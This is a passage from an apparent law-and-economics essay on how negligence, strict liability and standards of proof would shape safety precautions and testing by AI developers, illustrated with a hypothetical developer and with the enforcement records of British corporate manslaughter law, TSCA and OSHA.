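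Ramakrishnan is probably right about flagrant cases. A jury is unlikely to sympathise with a company that released an agent knowing that it might rob strangers and that nobody could stop it. But in the example above, the release does only $5 million more harm than good, and no jury could detect that by weighing all the uses of a general-purpose agent against all its risks. Weil's argument holds for close decisions like this one, and strict liability would handle them without requiring the jury to make that comparison.

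Strict liability would handle them correctly only if Halden collected the full value of its agent. Suppose the agent also brings $15 million of benefits to people who pay Halden nothing, such as researchers who build on it. The release would then be worth $40 million to society and cost $30 million, but under strict liability Halden still wouldn't go ahead, because it would earn only $25 million. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design such a subsidy for AI. A general grant would not stop Halden from disabling one useful but risky capability, since it would receive the grant either way and would avoid paying damages.

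### When fault is hard to prove

Let q be the chance that a careless Halden has to pay after a disaster. It accounts for everything that could go wrong for the victims, from failing to trace the attack to failing to persuade a jury. Assume for the moment that a careful Halden never pays. Carelessness then has an expected cost of 5 percent of $1 billion times q, or $50 million times q, while care costs $20 million. Care is cheaper only if q is greater than 0.4.

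Orrin's lawyers put their chance of winning at one in four. If the victims of the larger disaster faced the same odds, carelessness would cost Halden $12.5 million, and it would save $7.5 million by skipping the precaution. Settlements would do little to change this, since their size tends to depend on the chance of winning.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still trace the harm to Halden's agent. Suppose they can trace it with probability r and, under negligence, can then prove carelessness with probability s, so q is r multiplied by s. Being careful reduces Halden's expected damages by 40r under strict liability and by 50rs under negligence, so negligence gives the stronger incentive only if s is above 0.8. That threshold is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, four of the five percentage points. If the precaution removed only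 half the risk, negligence would give as strong an incentive as strict liability when victims could prove carelessness half the time.

Requiring proof that the breach caused the harm weakens the incentive further. One in five of Halden's disasters would have happened even if it had been careful. If courts could identify those disasters and excuse Halden from paying for them, carelessness would cost only 40q, and q would have to exceed 0.5 rather than 0.4. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, call this an "incremental" damage rule, because defendants pay only for the harm their violation added. They observe that courts sometimes make careless defendants pay for every accident when carelessness raises only the probability of harm. Judge Calabresi's approach in *Zuchowicz*, which lets a jury infer causation from the breach, has a similar effect,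 so it strengthens the incentive to take care as well as helping the individual victim.

### Mistakes against careful developers

Courts also sometimes blame careful developers by mistake. If a careful Halden has to pay after a fraction w of its disasters, care costs 20 + 10w, and q must exceed 0.4 + 0.2w. The effect is small here because careful developers have few disasters. Even if juries wrongly blamed a careful Halden after a quarter of its disasters, the threshold would rise only from 0.4 to 0.45.

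Wrongful findings have more influence on what a careful developer does next. Say w is 0.4, so Halden still expects to pay $4 million in damages after taking the precaution. For $3 million, it could buy outside reviews and extra paperwork that cut w to 0.05 without making the agent any safer. This would reduce its expected damages by $3.5 million, so Halden would spend the money even though nobody else would benefit.

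Uncertainty about the legal standard can thus lead to too much care as well as too little. In Calfee and Craswell's model, x is the riskiness of the defendant's conduct, L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find the conduct unlawful. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the defendant's incentive depends on the sign of this expression, in which a prime means the rate at which something rises with x:

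[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The part before the minus sign is the share of the extra harm from a slightly riskier choice that the defendant expects not to pay for. The part after it is the added risk of having to pay for the whole loss. If the expression is positive, the defendant takes too much risk, and if it is negative, too little.

L(x*) is very large for a frontier developer, but this makes excessive caution the usual result only if the chance of liability depends on the developer's conduct. If jurors cannot tell a thorough safety programme from a thin one, F′(x*) is close to zero and only the incentive to take too much risk remains. That incentive fades as F(x*) approaches one, because a developer that nearly always pays for the harm it causes has good reason to reduce it, much as under strict liability. If juries blamed Halden at the same rate q whether or not it was careful,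 care would save it 40q in damages and would be worth its cost once q exceeded 0.5. Below that rate, Halden takes the precaution only if evidence distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

Lawmakers can also adjust the standard of proof, which raises or lowers q and w together. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the choice of standard should depend on how much harmful conduct it deters and how much harmless conduct it discourages. Kaplow compares this choice to a doctor's decision whether to operate, which depends on the dangers of the disease and the surgery as well as the probability that the patient has the disease. On this view, there is little reason to use the usual civil standard, more likely than not, except that 50 percent is an obvious number to choose.

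Suppose that under the usual standard q is 0.35 and w is 0.02. Carelessness costs Halden $17.5 million and care costs $20.2 million, so it is careless. A lower standard raises q to 0.5 and w to 0.1. Carelessness now costs $25 million and care $21 million, so Halden takes the precaution, as does every developer in its position. Every later finding of liability is then a mistake, because all of these developers are careful. The lower standard has still cut expected harm from $50 million to $10 million per release, so the accuracy of its verdicts is a poor measure of its success. Kaplow likewise warns that a stricter burden of proof can sometimes increase the number of wrongful convictions.

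Kaplow writes about the burden of persuasion. Other economists, including Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in a 1997 article, have studied who should bear the burden of production, emphasizing what evidence costs each side. If Orrin needs a $1.5 million expert to reconstruct what Halden could show from its own test calendar for $20,000, putting the burden on Halden saves money. It also raises q, because fewer victims give up. The saving depends on Halden having kept the calendar.

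### Raising the penalty

If careless developers often escape liability, a legislature could make those who get caught pay more. When q is 0.25, quadrupling damages to $4 billion brings the expected cost of carelessness back to $50 million (a quarter of 5 percent of $4 billion). The general rule is to set damages at the harm multiplied by 1/q. Shavell recommends this where injurers can hide, as when a firm dumps toxic waste at night, but not where everyone can see who caused the harm. Becker goes further, calculating that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society saves money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily.

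For negligence, a multiplier of 1/q is often too high. In this example, a multiplier just over 1.6 would be enough to make Halden careful, since 12.5 × 1.6 = 20. A higher multiplier mainly increases what careful developers pay when juries wrongly find them negligent, and so what they spend on defensive paperwork. Calfee and Craswell show that 1/q is the right multiplier when defendants pay only for the harm their violation added. When defendants pay for the whole loss, the multiplier should be smaller, and sometimes less than one. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) compares several ways of setting penalties and finds that the 1/q formula also fails to give the best penalty in many cases.

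A court could in theory calculate a separate multiplier for each defendant, but the most blatant offenders would then pay the least, because they are usually the easiest to catch. For the same harm, a developer whose carelessness was obvious, with a q of 0.8, would owe $1.25 billion, while one whose carelessness was subtle, with a q of 0.2, would owe $5 billion. The court would also need to know q, which is hard to estimate because courts see only the cases that victims bring.

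Multiplying damages is also difficult under American law. Private lawsuits do this mainly through punitive damages, which usually require proof of something worse than carelessness, so the multiplier is least available where fault is hardest to prove. Statutory fines can also be far too low. Under SB 53, Halden would owe at most $1 million per violation if it promised this precaution in its safety framework and then skipped it. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out, a single fine would be at most a twentieth of what Halden had saved.

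### Limited assets

No multiplier can make a company pay more than it has. If Halden has $300 million in assets, carelessness can cost it at most 5 percent of that, or $15 million. The precaution costs $20 million, so taking it would lose Halden money under either rule, even with perfect proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than $100 million.

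Shavell also found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In Halden's case, a careful company pays no damages under negligence, so if fault is certain to be proved, it needs only $400 million in assets for care to be worth the cost (5 percent of $400 million is $20 million). Under strict liability it needs $500 million, because it must still pay for the disasters that care fails to prevent. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence for AI, since the worst disasters could bankrupt even the richest developers.

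Negligence's advantage depends on victims being able to prove fault. If they can prove carelessness only 80 percent of the time, negligence also requires $500 million in assets, and at 40 percent it requires $1 billion. Economists also dispute the theory. Shavell treats care as effort rather than money. Most of Halden's care costs money, and in that case strict liability produces more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, likewise find that negligence can lead to less care.

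One of Ramakrishnan's own examples shows how narrow the advantage can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and the risk is 2 percent if it does nothing. It can choose between three safety programmes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1 percent;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5 percent;
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1 percent.

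Ramakrishnan writes that negligence liability gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme, but the figures support this only for the advanced one. The basic programme costs the developer $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. The developer would spend $50 million on the advanced programme to avoid liability if victims could prove carelessness more than 80 percent of the time. It would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, even if courts never made a mistake. Yet the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, with an expected total cost of $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced programme and $2.01 billion for the basic one.

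An insurer could pay what the developer cannot, but a company with $300 million in assets has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself. Even when companies do buy cover, Shavell expects care to improve only where insurers can check precautions cheaply and set premiums accordingly. An insurer can confirm that Halden installed an access control more easily than it can judge how well Halden's staff interpret test results. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists injurers' inability to pay and the chance that they will never be sued among the four main factors in choosing between liability and direct regulation. Both factors favour regulation for the largest AI risks.

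### The incentive not to test

So far q has been fixed, but a developer can change it. Suppose Halden does not yet know whether its agent is dangerous but could find out by testing it. If it never tests, victims will find little in its files and will prove carelessness with probability 0.3. If it tests, finds the danger and does nothing, the test report will raise that probability to 0.8.

If the agent is dangerous, staying ignorant has an expected cost to Halden of 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million. After a test, Halden can either ignore the result, at an expected cost of $40 million, or take the precaution for $20 million. Testing therefore costs at least $20 million plus the price of the test, so staying ignorant is cheaper. This holds however likely Halden thinks the danger is, because that likelihood reduces both the $15 million and the $20 million in the same proportion. For society,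 a test that led to the precaution would reduce the total cost from $50 million to $30 million.

Requiring a higher level of fault lowers the cost of ignorance further. A developer that never tested leaves very little evidence that it knew of the risk, so if victims must prove recklessness, their chance of success might fall to 0.05. That would cut the cost of ignorance to $2.5 million. If Illinois SB 3444 had become law, its immunity would have had this flaw for the largest disasters.

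The table compares the two choices for an agent that is in fact dangerous, leaving out the price of the test itself.

| Liability rule | Halden never tests | Halden tests and takes the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence; a test raises the chance of proving fault from 0.3 to 0.8 | $15m | $20m | Ignorance |
| Recklessness; the chance of proving fault without a test is 0.05 | $2.5m | $20m | Ignorance |
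| Strict liability; victims can always prove causation | $50m | $30m | Testing |
| Strict liability; a test raises the chance of proving causation from 0.5 to 0.9 | $25m | $29m | Ignorance |

Strict liability solves the problem only if victims can prove causation without the developer's help. When they can, Halden saves money by testing as long as the test costs less than $20 million. But a test can also supply evidence of causation. If Halden's records show its agent breaking into a practice server in the same unusual way as in the real attack, the victims have a much better chance of tracing the attack to Halden. If testing raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9, Halden can again expect to pay less by not testing.

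Legal scholars noticed this incentive long before frontier AI. In a 1997 article that Ramakrishnan cites, Wendy Wagner described it among makers of toxic products. Victims have to prove that a chemical caused their illness, and a manufacturer that never studies the chemical deprives them of the science they need. In 1994, Jennifer Arlen identified a related problem in corporate criminal law. A company that polices its staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers others, and prosecutors can then charge the company for those.

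Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability would at best partly solve the problem, because evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also reward riskier releases. If Halden publishes an agent's weights, it has no logs of how people use the agent, and victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Suppose publication raises the risk of disaster to 8 percent but cuts the chance of tracing the disaster to Halden from 0.9 to 0.3. Under strict liability, publishing without precautions costs Halden $24 million (0.3 × $80 million). Keeping the agent on its own servers and taking the precaution costs $29 million, so Halden publishes.

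Under negligence, the safer choice costs only $20 million, because Halden pays no damages if it is careful. Publishing still costs up to $24 million if juries treat it as careless. The numbers therefore support Ramakrishnan only if victims who trace the attack can prove carelessness more than five times in six. If they succeed less often, Halden publishes under either rule.

Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is weaker for agents that run on the developer's servers, where logs can connect them to the harm. The main question there is whether the developer's own tests add much to the victims' proof of causation. Ignoring the price of the test, strict liability makes testing worthwhile for Halden if victims have a 90 percent chance of proving causation with the test and at least a 58 percent chance without it. Negligence could also make testing worthwhile if juries treated the absence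 of a test as carelessness often enough to raise the untested developer's q above 0.4. Duties to test and keep records would make juries more likely to do so.

### What fault trials make public

The calculations have left out one benefit of fault requirements. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that trials about fault produce information for people outside the case. A victim who must prove carelessness has to find out what the company knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Under strict liability, the victim has less reason to investigate these things. Ramakrishnan, who presents their argument, also cites evidence that lawyers for injured drivers and passengers have directly helped start car recalls. He also cites studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred misconduct more than the money it had to pay.

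Reputation can change the results above. Suppose public proof of carelessness costs Halden another $1 billion in lost business. Carelessness then costs $100q million instead of $50q million, and taking care saves money once q exceeds 0.2. The incentive not to test can disappear too. At a q of 0.3, not testing costs $30 million, so Halden would rather test and take the precaution as long as the test costs less than $10 million.

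Ramakrishnan accepts that this argument has some force but would still let the victim of a clear malfunction reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. One reason is that it seems wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mostly benefits other people. Another is that victims would often investigate anyway, because proof of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The family in *Raine*, for example, alleged rushed testing, although a court might have let them rely on the chatbot's behaviour alone.

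The argument is also weaker when fault is very hard to prove, because trials reveal information only if victims sue and their cases go far enough. Many victims then never file, and others settle before a trial makes the documents public. A fault requirement is therefore likely to produce the most information where victims have a fair chance of proving fault.

### What the model leaves out

People within Halden may have different priorities, though the analysis so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker. A launch manager may care about this quarter's revenue, a lawyer about a lawsuit in three years, and an engineer about whether the agent is safe. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the lawyers more influence, because they can tell the company's leaders that good testing will help protect it from ruin. Under strict liability, they could promise only that testing would reduce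 accidents. But lawyers who understand the testing calculation above might also advise against putting worrying results in writing.

Developers also have reasons to test apart from liability. Some of their staff care about safety for its own sake, and customers avoid agents that damage their systems. Shavell's 1980 article suggests that customers can protect themselves this way only when they know how risky each seller's product is. Strangers like Orrin can't put this pressure on Halden, because they buy nothing from it.

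Victims can take precautions too. Orrin could have fixed the flaw in its login software, but it would have less reason to do so if the law compensated it in full regardless of its own care. Courts can address this by reducing or refusing damages for careless victims. However, Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on each side's care and the harm done can also get both sides to limit their risky activities to the right amount.

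The 1980 model also leaves out legal costs and risk aversion. Fault is expensive to litigate, but strict liability attracts more claims, and Shavell found no clear reason in his later survey to expect either rule to cost less overall. Risk aversion could matter more for a company that a single judgment might destroy. Its managers might pay for the precaution even at a q of 0.3, when the expected damages alone would not justify it.

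The hardest quantity to estimate is q, because too few lawsuits against AI developers have reached a verdict. The best available evidence comes from older statutes that also required proof of what a company knew or intended.

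## Statutes that went unenforced because an element could not be proved

Under the old law, British prosecutors tried for decades to convict large companies of manslaughter but never succeeded. American regulators restricted very few toxic chemicals, and American prosecutors have seldom charged employers whose safety violations killed a worker. Critics of each law have blamed an element that was too hard to prove. The enforcement records support that explanation for the old British law, but only partly for the American ones.

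### British corporate manslaughter

Before 2008, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a senior person, usually a director, was personally guilty of the crime. Judges called this person the company's "directing mind and will". Roper (2022) explains in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* that prosecutors also could not combine several people's failings into one serious enough for a conviction. The rule worked well enough against a small builder whose owner ran the site. But in a large company, directors rarely do the work that kills somebody, and the decisions behind a death are spread over many people.

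The best-known failure followed the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. According to Douglas's *Master or Servant*, 193 people died, and prosecutors charged eight defendants with manslaughter, including the owner, P&O European Ferries. The court rejected P&O's argument that only a human being could commit manslaughter. But the prosecution also had to prove that the risk of the ferry sailing with its doors open and capsizing had been "obvious". The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* quotes the judge's objection: "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." The seven individuals went free, and so did the company, because it could not be convicted without a guilty director. An official inquiry had already found carelessness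 at every level of the company. Ships' captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore had refused.

Ten years later, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 151. The operator, Great Western Trains, had let it run with one driver and with both of its systems for preventing such an accident switched off. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter by gross negligence but charged no director. The trial judge ruled that the company could not be guilty unless an identified person was. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), though it accepted that prosecutors could prove gross negligence without any evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

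Great Western Trains then pleaded guilty over the same crash to exposing the public to safety risks under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act placed the duty to protect the public on the company itself, so prosecutors did not need a guilty director. The judge fined the company £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". Both charges concerned the same company and crash and differed only in their elements, so Southall is unusually strong evidence that an element blocked a conviction. The need for a guilty director also affected a case that never came to trial. Personnel Today reported that prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against Railtrack, the company that ran the tracks, over the death of a train driver at a trackside telephone.

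Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which took effect in April 2008. A company is now guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's part in this was a "substantial" element of the breach. Prosecutors can combine the conduct of several senior managers, even if none of them was grossly negligent alone.

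| | Old law | 2007 Act, to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations prosecuted | 30 | 42 |
| Organisations convicted | 8 (27 percent) | 29 (69 percent) |
| Convicted organisations with turnover above £50 million | 0 | 1 |
| Average fine | About £35,500 | Just over £300,000 |

Most of the newer cases did not test the new rule. Twenty of the 29 convicted companies pleaded guilty, and about 25 had a turnover of £10 million or less. The one large company, CAV Aerospace, had a turnover of £73 million. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical, employed eight people, and its only director had been on site shortly before a pit collapsed on a geologist. Prosecutors could probably have won that conviction under the old law.

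Roper also found that five of the 13 organisations that escaped conviction were large or very large. Prosecutors therefore convicted one of the six large organisations they charged, compared with 28 of the 36 smaller ones. The Act was supposed to narrow this gap, although six large organisations are too few to give a reliable conviction rate, and some of them pleaded guilty to a safety offence instead.

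The Crown Prosecution Service's later *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions in England and Wales from 2011 to 2023. The match with Roper's total of 29 is a coincidence, because Roper's includes five convictions in Northern Ireland and stops in 2021. Prosecutions peaked at eight in 2015 and have not exceeded four in any year since 2017. The series is imperfect, since it shows none in 2019, when Roper records an acquittal in Exeter.

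The government had predicted 10 to 13 additional prosecutions a year, or 3 to 4 percent of work-related deaths. Roper argues that critics have judged the Act too harshly, given that fewer people now die at work. With an average of 145 deaths a year, 3 to 4 percent comes to 40 to 60 prosecutions in a decade, and the actual number was 42.

That benchmark may be too easy to meet. If 10 to 13 prosecutions were 3 to 4 percent of deaths, the government must have had about 330 deaths a year in mind. Only 247 workers died in 2006/07, so the forecast probably included members of the public. Reducing the forecast in proportion to the fall in workers' deaths, from 247 to 145, gives about 59 to 76 prosecutions in a decade. The Act fell short of that by roughly 30 to 45 percent.

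### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) mainly regulated chemicals, but it gave the government a similar problem of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it found an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. It then had to choose the least burdensome adequate restriction. Finding an unreasonable risk resembled finding breach in a negligence case, because EPA had to weigh a chemical's harm against the value of its uses.

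EPA also struggled to get the evidence. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that EPA had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could require companies to supply data on it. Orrin has much the same difficulty when it must plead a plausible case against Halden before seeing Halden's files.

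EPA chose asbestos as its test case. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the ban aside.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit held that EPA had not shown an asbestos ban to be the least burdensome adequate measure, though it did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer. EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save. The judges also looked at each product separately. EPA's figures work out at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved for the whole ban, but $43 million to $76 million per life for asbestos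 pipe, where a ban would have saved about three lives. EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, lives it had not counted. The court answered that unquantified benefits were not a "trump card" that could justify any cost.

EPA had strong proof of danger but lost because it had not ruled out the alternatives to a ban. The judges wrote that a ban could not stand if *any* other regulation would achieve an acceptable level of risk. Taken literally, that requires an agency to show that every milder measure its opponents can think of would be inadequate.

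By GAO's count, EPA used its power over existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, out of tens of thousands in commerce. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gives a total of nine, which appears to include new chemicals that EPA regulated under another part of the Act. In 2006, EPA officials told GAO that the high standard of proof generally discouraged them from trying to use this power.

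Congress amended TSCA in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which it weighs only when choosing a restriction. Congress also deleted the least-burdensome requirement and let EPA order tests without first proving a risk. According to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), Democrats got these changes by agreeing that states could not restrict a chemical that EPA had found safe enough.

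The amendment took costs out of the finding of unreasonable risk, but EPA must still prove the risk, and its restrictions are still not easy to defend. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA finished the first step for its initial ten chemicals on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines, partly because of poor workforce planning. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the risk finding behind it. Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges found EPA's analysis unsupported by substantial evidence.

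EPA had also banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, a common form of asbestos (*Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use*, 2024). In November 2026 this became the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, according to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026). But the Fifth Circuit left the ban in place only because none of the challengers had shown a concrete injury that entitled them to sue, and it did not consider whether EPA had proved its case (*Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026).

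### Willful violations that kill workers

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer commits a federal crime if it willfully violates a safety standard and the violation causes an employee's death. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean intentional disregard of the standard or plain indifference to it, so carelessness is not enough.

Prosecutors must prove every element of the offense under the Occupational Safety and Health Act beyond a reasonable doubt. They must show that the employer broke a specific safety standard, because breaching the Act's general duty to keep workplaces safe is not a crime. They must also show that someone knew of the standard or did not care about it, and that the violation caused the death. Even when the case is strong, a supervisor who sent workers into danger may escape conviction, because a federal appeals court held in *United States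 v. Doig* (1991) that an employee cannot be convicted of aiding the employer's crime.

Since 1970, federal prosecutors have brought an average of about two cases a year over worker deaths involving willful violations. About 5,000 American workers die of injuries at work each year. Most of those deaths involve no willful violation, but the gap between deaths and prosecutions is still very large.

Congress has never amended the willfulness element, though members have repeatedly introduced a Protecting America's Workers Act that would replace "willfully" with "knowingly" and make the crime a felony. The maximum prison term for a first offence remains six months, compared with a year for harassing a wild burro on federal land. In 2015, the Justice Department tried to work around the problem by encouraging prosecutors to look for environmental crimes in the same incidents, since those carry longer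 sentences. Prosecutions for workers' deaths have remained rare.

### Laws that are easier to prove

The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from people who knowingly submit false bills to it. Some courts had required proof that the defendant specifically intended to defraud the government. In 1986, Congress eliminated that requirement and defined "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, as well as actual knowledge. A contractor can no longer escape liability by deliberately avoiding learning whether its bills are accurate.

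The Act has since brought in more than $78 billion, but the 1986 amendment did more than change the definition. It also raised damages from double to triple the government's loss and gave whistleblowers who sued on the government's behalf up to 30 percent of the money. Justice Department statistics suggest that this reward increased enforcement more than the new definition did. Whistleblowers filed about 30 suits in 1987 and 979 in 2024, while the number of cases the government started on its own fell by more than half in the first two decades after the amendment. The new definition made those cases easier to prove too, so it cannot alone explain the growth.

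Britain's Bribery Act 2010 changed the element more radically. Prosecutors previously had to show that someone who counted as the company's "directing mind", such as a director, took part in the bribery. Under the newer offence of failing to prevent bribery, they need only prove that somebody working for the company paid a bribe to benefit it. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

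Prosecutors have used this law successfully against large companies, which escaped manslaughter charges. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million over charges that included failure to prevent bribery, and the oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty in 2021 and had to pay £77 million. In 2018, a jury rejected the adequate-procedures defence of Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had little more than general policies. But Rolls-Royce settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company pays and reforms. Such agreements became available in Britain only in 2014 and would have produced some settlements under the old rule as well.

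Parliament has copied the offence for other crimes, with mixed results. Prosecutors did not bring their first charge for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion until 2025, almost eight years after that offence took effect.

Under American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving that he knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. John Park, its president, had left the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can defend against such a charge by showing that it was impossible to prevent the violation.

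Prosecutors nevertheless use this doctrine sparingly, and officials and judges still consider fault even though the statute does not require it. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance, knowledge is not required, but it is one factor staff may consider before recommending a prosecution. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak. The trial judge had found that they knew or should have known of the risk.

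### Other explanations for the low counts

Comparing Scotland with Northern Ireland helps test how much the element matters, because the 2007 Act requires it in both places and has led to very different numbers of cases. The government expected about two prosecutions a year in Scotland, but the safety charity RoSPA cites trade union research that found none. Northern Ireland has about a third of Scotland's population and has had five convictions. Roper suggests that Scottish prosecutors may be less willing to bring these cases and that the offence fits poorly with Scottish homicide law.

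Prosecutors can also settle for an easier charge. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* covers 25 cases up to April 2017, and the company also faced a safety charge in 18 of them. Prosecutors charged individuals with manslaughter in 13 but did not pursue the charges. Britain's safety regulator wins about 92 percent of its prosecutions, so a guilty plea to a safety offence is an attractive alternative to a long manslaughter trial. Roper concludes that the main reason for the small number of corporate manslaughter cases is this complicated enforcement system, rather than the need to prove senior management's role.

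The two causes in that conclusion are hard to separate. Prosecutors accept guilty pleas to safety offences partly because manslaughter is harder to prove. The Open University's *Corporate Killing With Impunity*, written after the eleventh conviction, puts part of the blame on the Act itself. Large defendants can also afford better lawyers, which would produce the same pattern even if the element did not favour them. An NHS hospital trust spent nearly £500,000 defeating a manslaughter charge, well above the average fine.

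The argument for other causes is stronger with TSCA. Rothschild used EPA's internal records to show that the White House budget office delayed the asbestos ban after industry lobbying. EPA then weakened its case by ignoring risks to the general population, assuming that protective equipment would work, and refusing to put a dollar value on the lives the ban would save. Rothschild calculates that a fuller analysis would have shown the ban's benefits exceeded its costs.

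EPA could also have tried again. Its general counsel thought the judges mainly wanted evidence that EPA had considered milder measures. But the staff were demoralised, political appointees gave them little support, and companies were already giving up asbestos. EPA issued all five of its restrictions before the 1991 decision, but even then it averaged only about one every three years, which suggests the ruling was not the main reason it used the power so little.

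Still, Rothschild's evidence does not rule out that the difficulty of proving the element contributed to the lack of enforcement. EPA staff had lost their strongest case after ten years of work, which gave them good reason to avoid a weaker one. Asbestos had an unusually clear link between dose and disease. Many other chemicals lack such a link, and EPA might have been unable to meet the same standard for most of them even if it had won a second asbestos case.

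For workers' deaths, the low penalty probably explains the lack of prosecutions better than the difficulty of proving willfulness. Safety inspectors allege willful violations in civil cases several hundred times in a typical year, so the evidence often exists, although civil cases have a lower standard of proof. A federal prosecutor has little reason to spend a year on a case that can end in at most six months in prison. The proposed amendment would both raise the sentence and lower the fault requirement, so if Congress passed it and prosecutions rose, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

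An element that is hard to prove seems to hinder enforcement most where officials have an easier alternative. British prosecutors could accept a guilty plea to a safety offence, and EPA could ask companies to phase out asbestos voluntarily. In the Southall case, by contrast, prosecutors wanted a manslaughter trial and had already begun one, and they stopped only because they could not prove the element.

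### What carries over to AI developers

The directing-mind rule would not block Orrin's claim against Halden. American civil courts and federal criminal courts generally hold a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. Some state criminal codes follow the Model Penal Code, which for many crimes requires a senior manager to have authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. If one engineer saw the test results and somebody else approved the release, courts disagree about whether they can combine what the two knew to establish the recklessness or intent that some laws require.

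The judge's objection in the ferry case applies more directly, because AB 316 still allows Halden to make the same argument, that the harm was not foreseeable. Each published incident and each test that shows similar behaviour weakens this argument. It is strongest for the first accident of a new kind, which may also be the worst.

The state has a harder time proving its case against large companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that would be large by British standards. British prosecutors, who must prove that senior managers played a substantial part, have won one conviction in six cases against companies of that size. California's attorney general does not have to prove this and has to meet only the civil standard of proof. The Bribery Act is probably a better guide to how large companies fare when prosecutors don't have to prove a director's guilt or poor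 precautions.

TSCA is most relevant to proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, such as the one senators were negotiating in September 2026. EPA had decades of medical evidence on asbestos and still lost, while an agency trying to stop a model before release would have only predictions of harm. Its chances would depend largely on whether it had to rule out milder measures, such as disabling one capability, and whether it could order tests without first proving that the model was dangerous.

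The rule that only a breach of a specific standard can be a crime would also cause trouble in AI, which has few settled standards. SB 53 partly avoids this by holding developers to their own safety frameworks. However, its penalties are small for companies of this size, and the attorney general's office has many other laws to enforce. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty. A developer that sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly misstated its safety testing could be liable under the False Claims Act, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

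Enforcement counts will be less informative for AI. Britain has more than a hundred deaths at work every year, so two or three manslaughter prosecutions a year are some evidence of how well the law works. A disaster large enough to meet SB 53's threshold may not happen for decades, so a lack of penalties would not show whether the law worked. Breaches of the disclosure duties should be more common, so enforcement of those duties would be a better early test.

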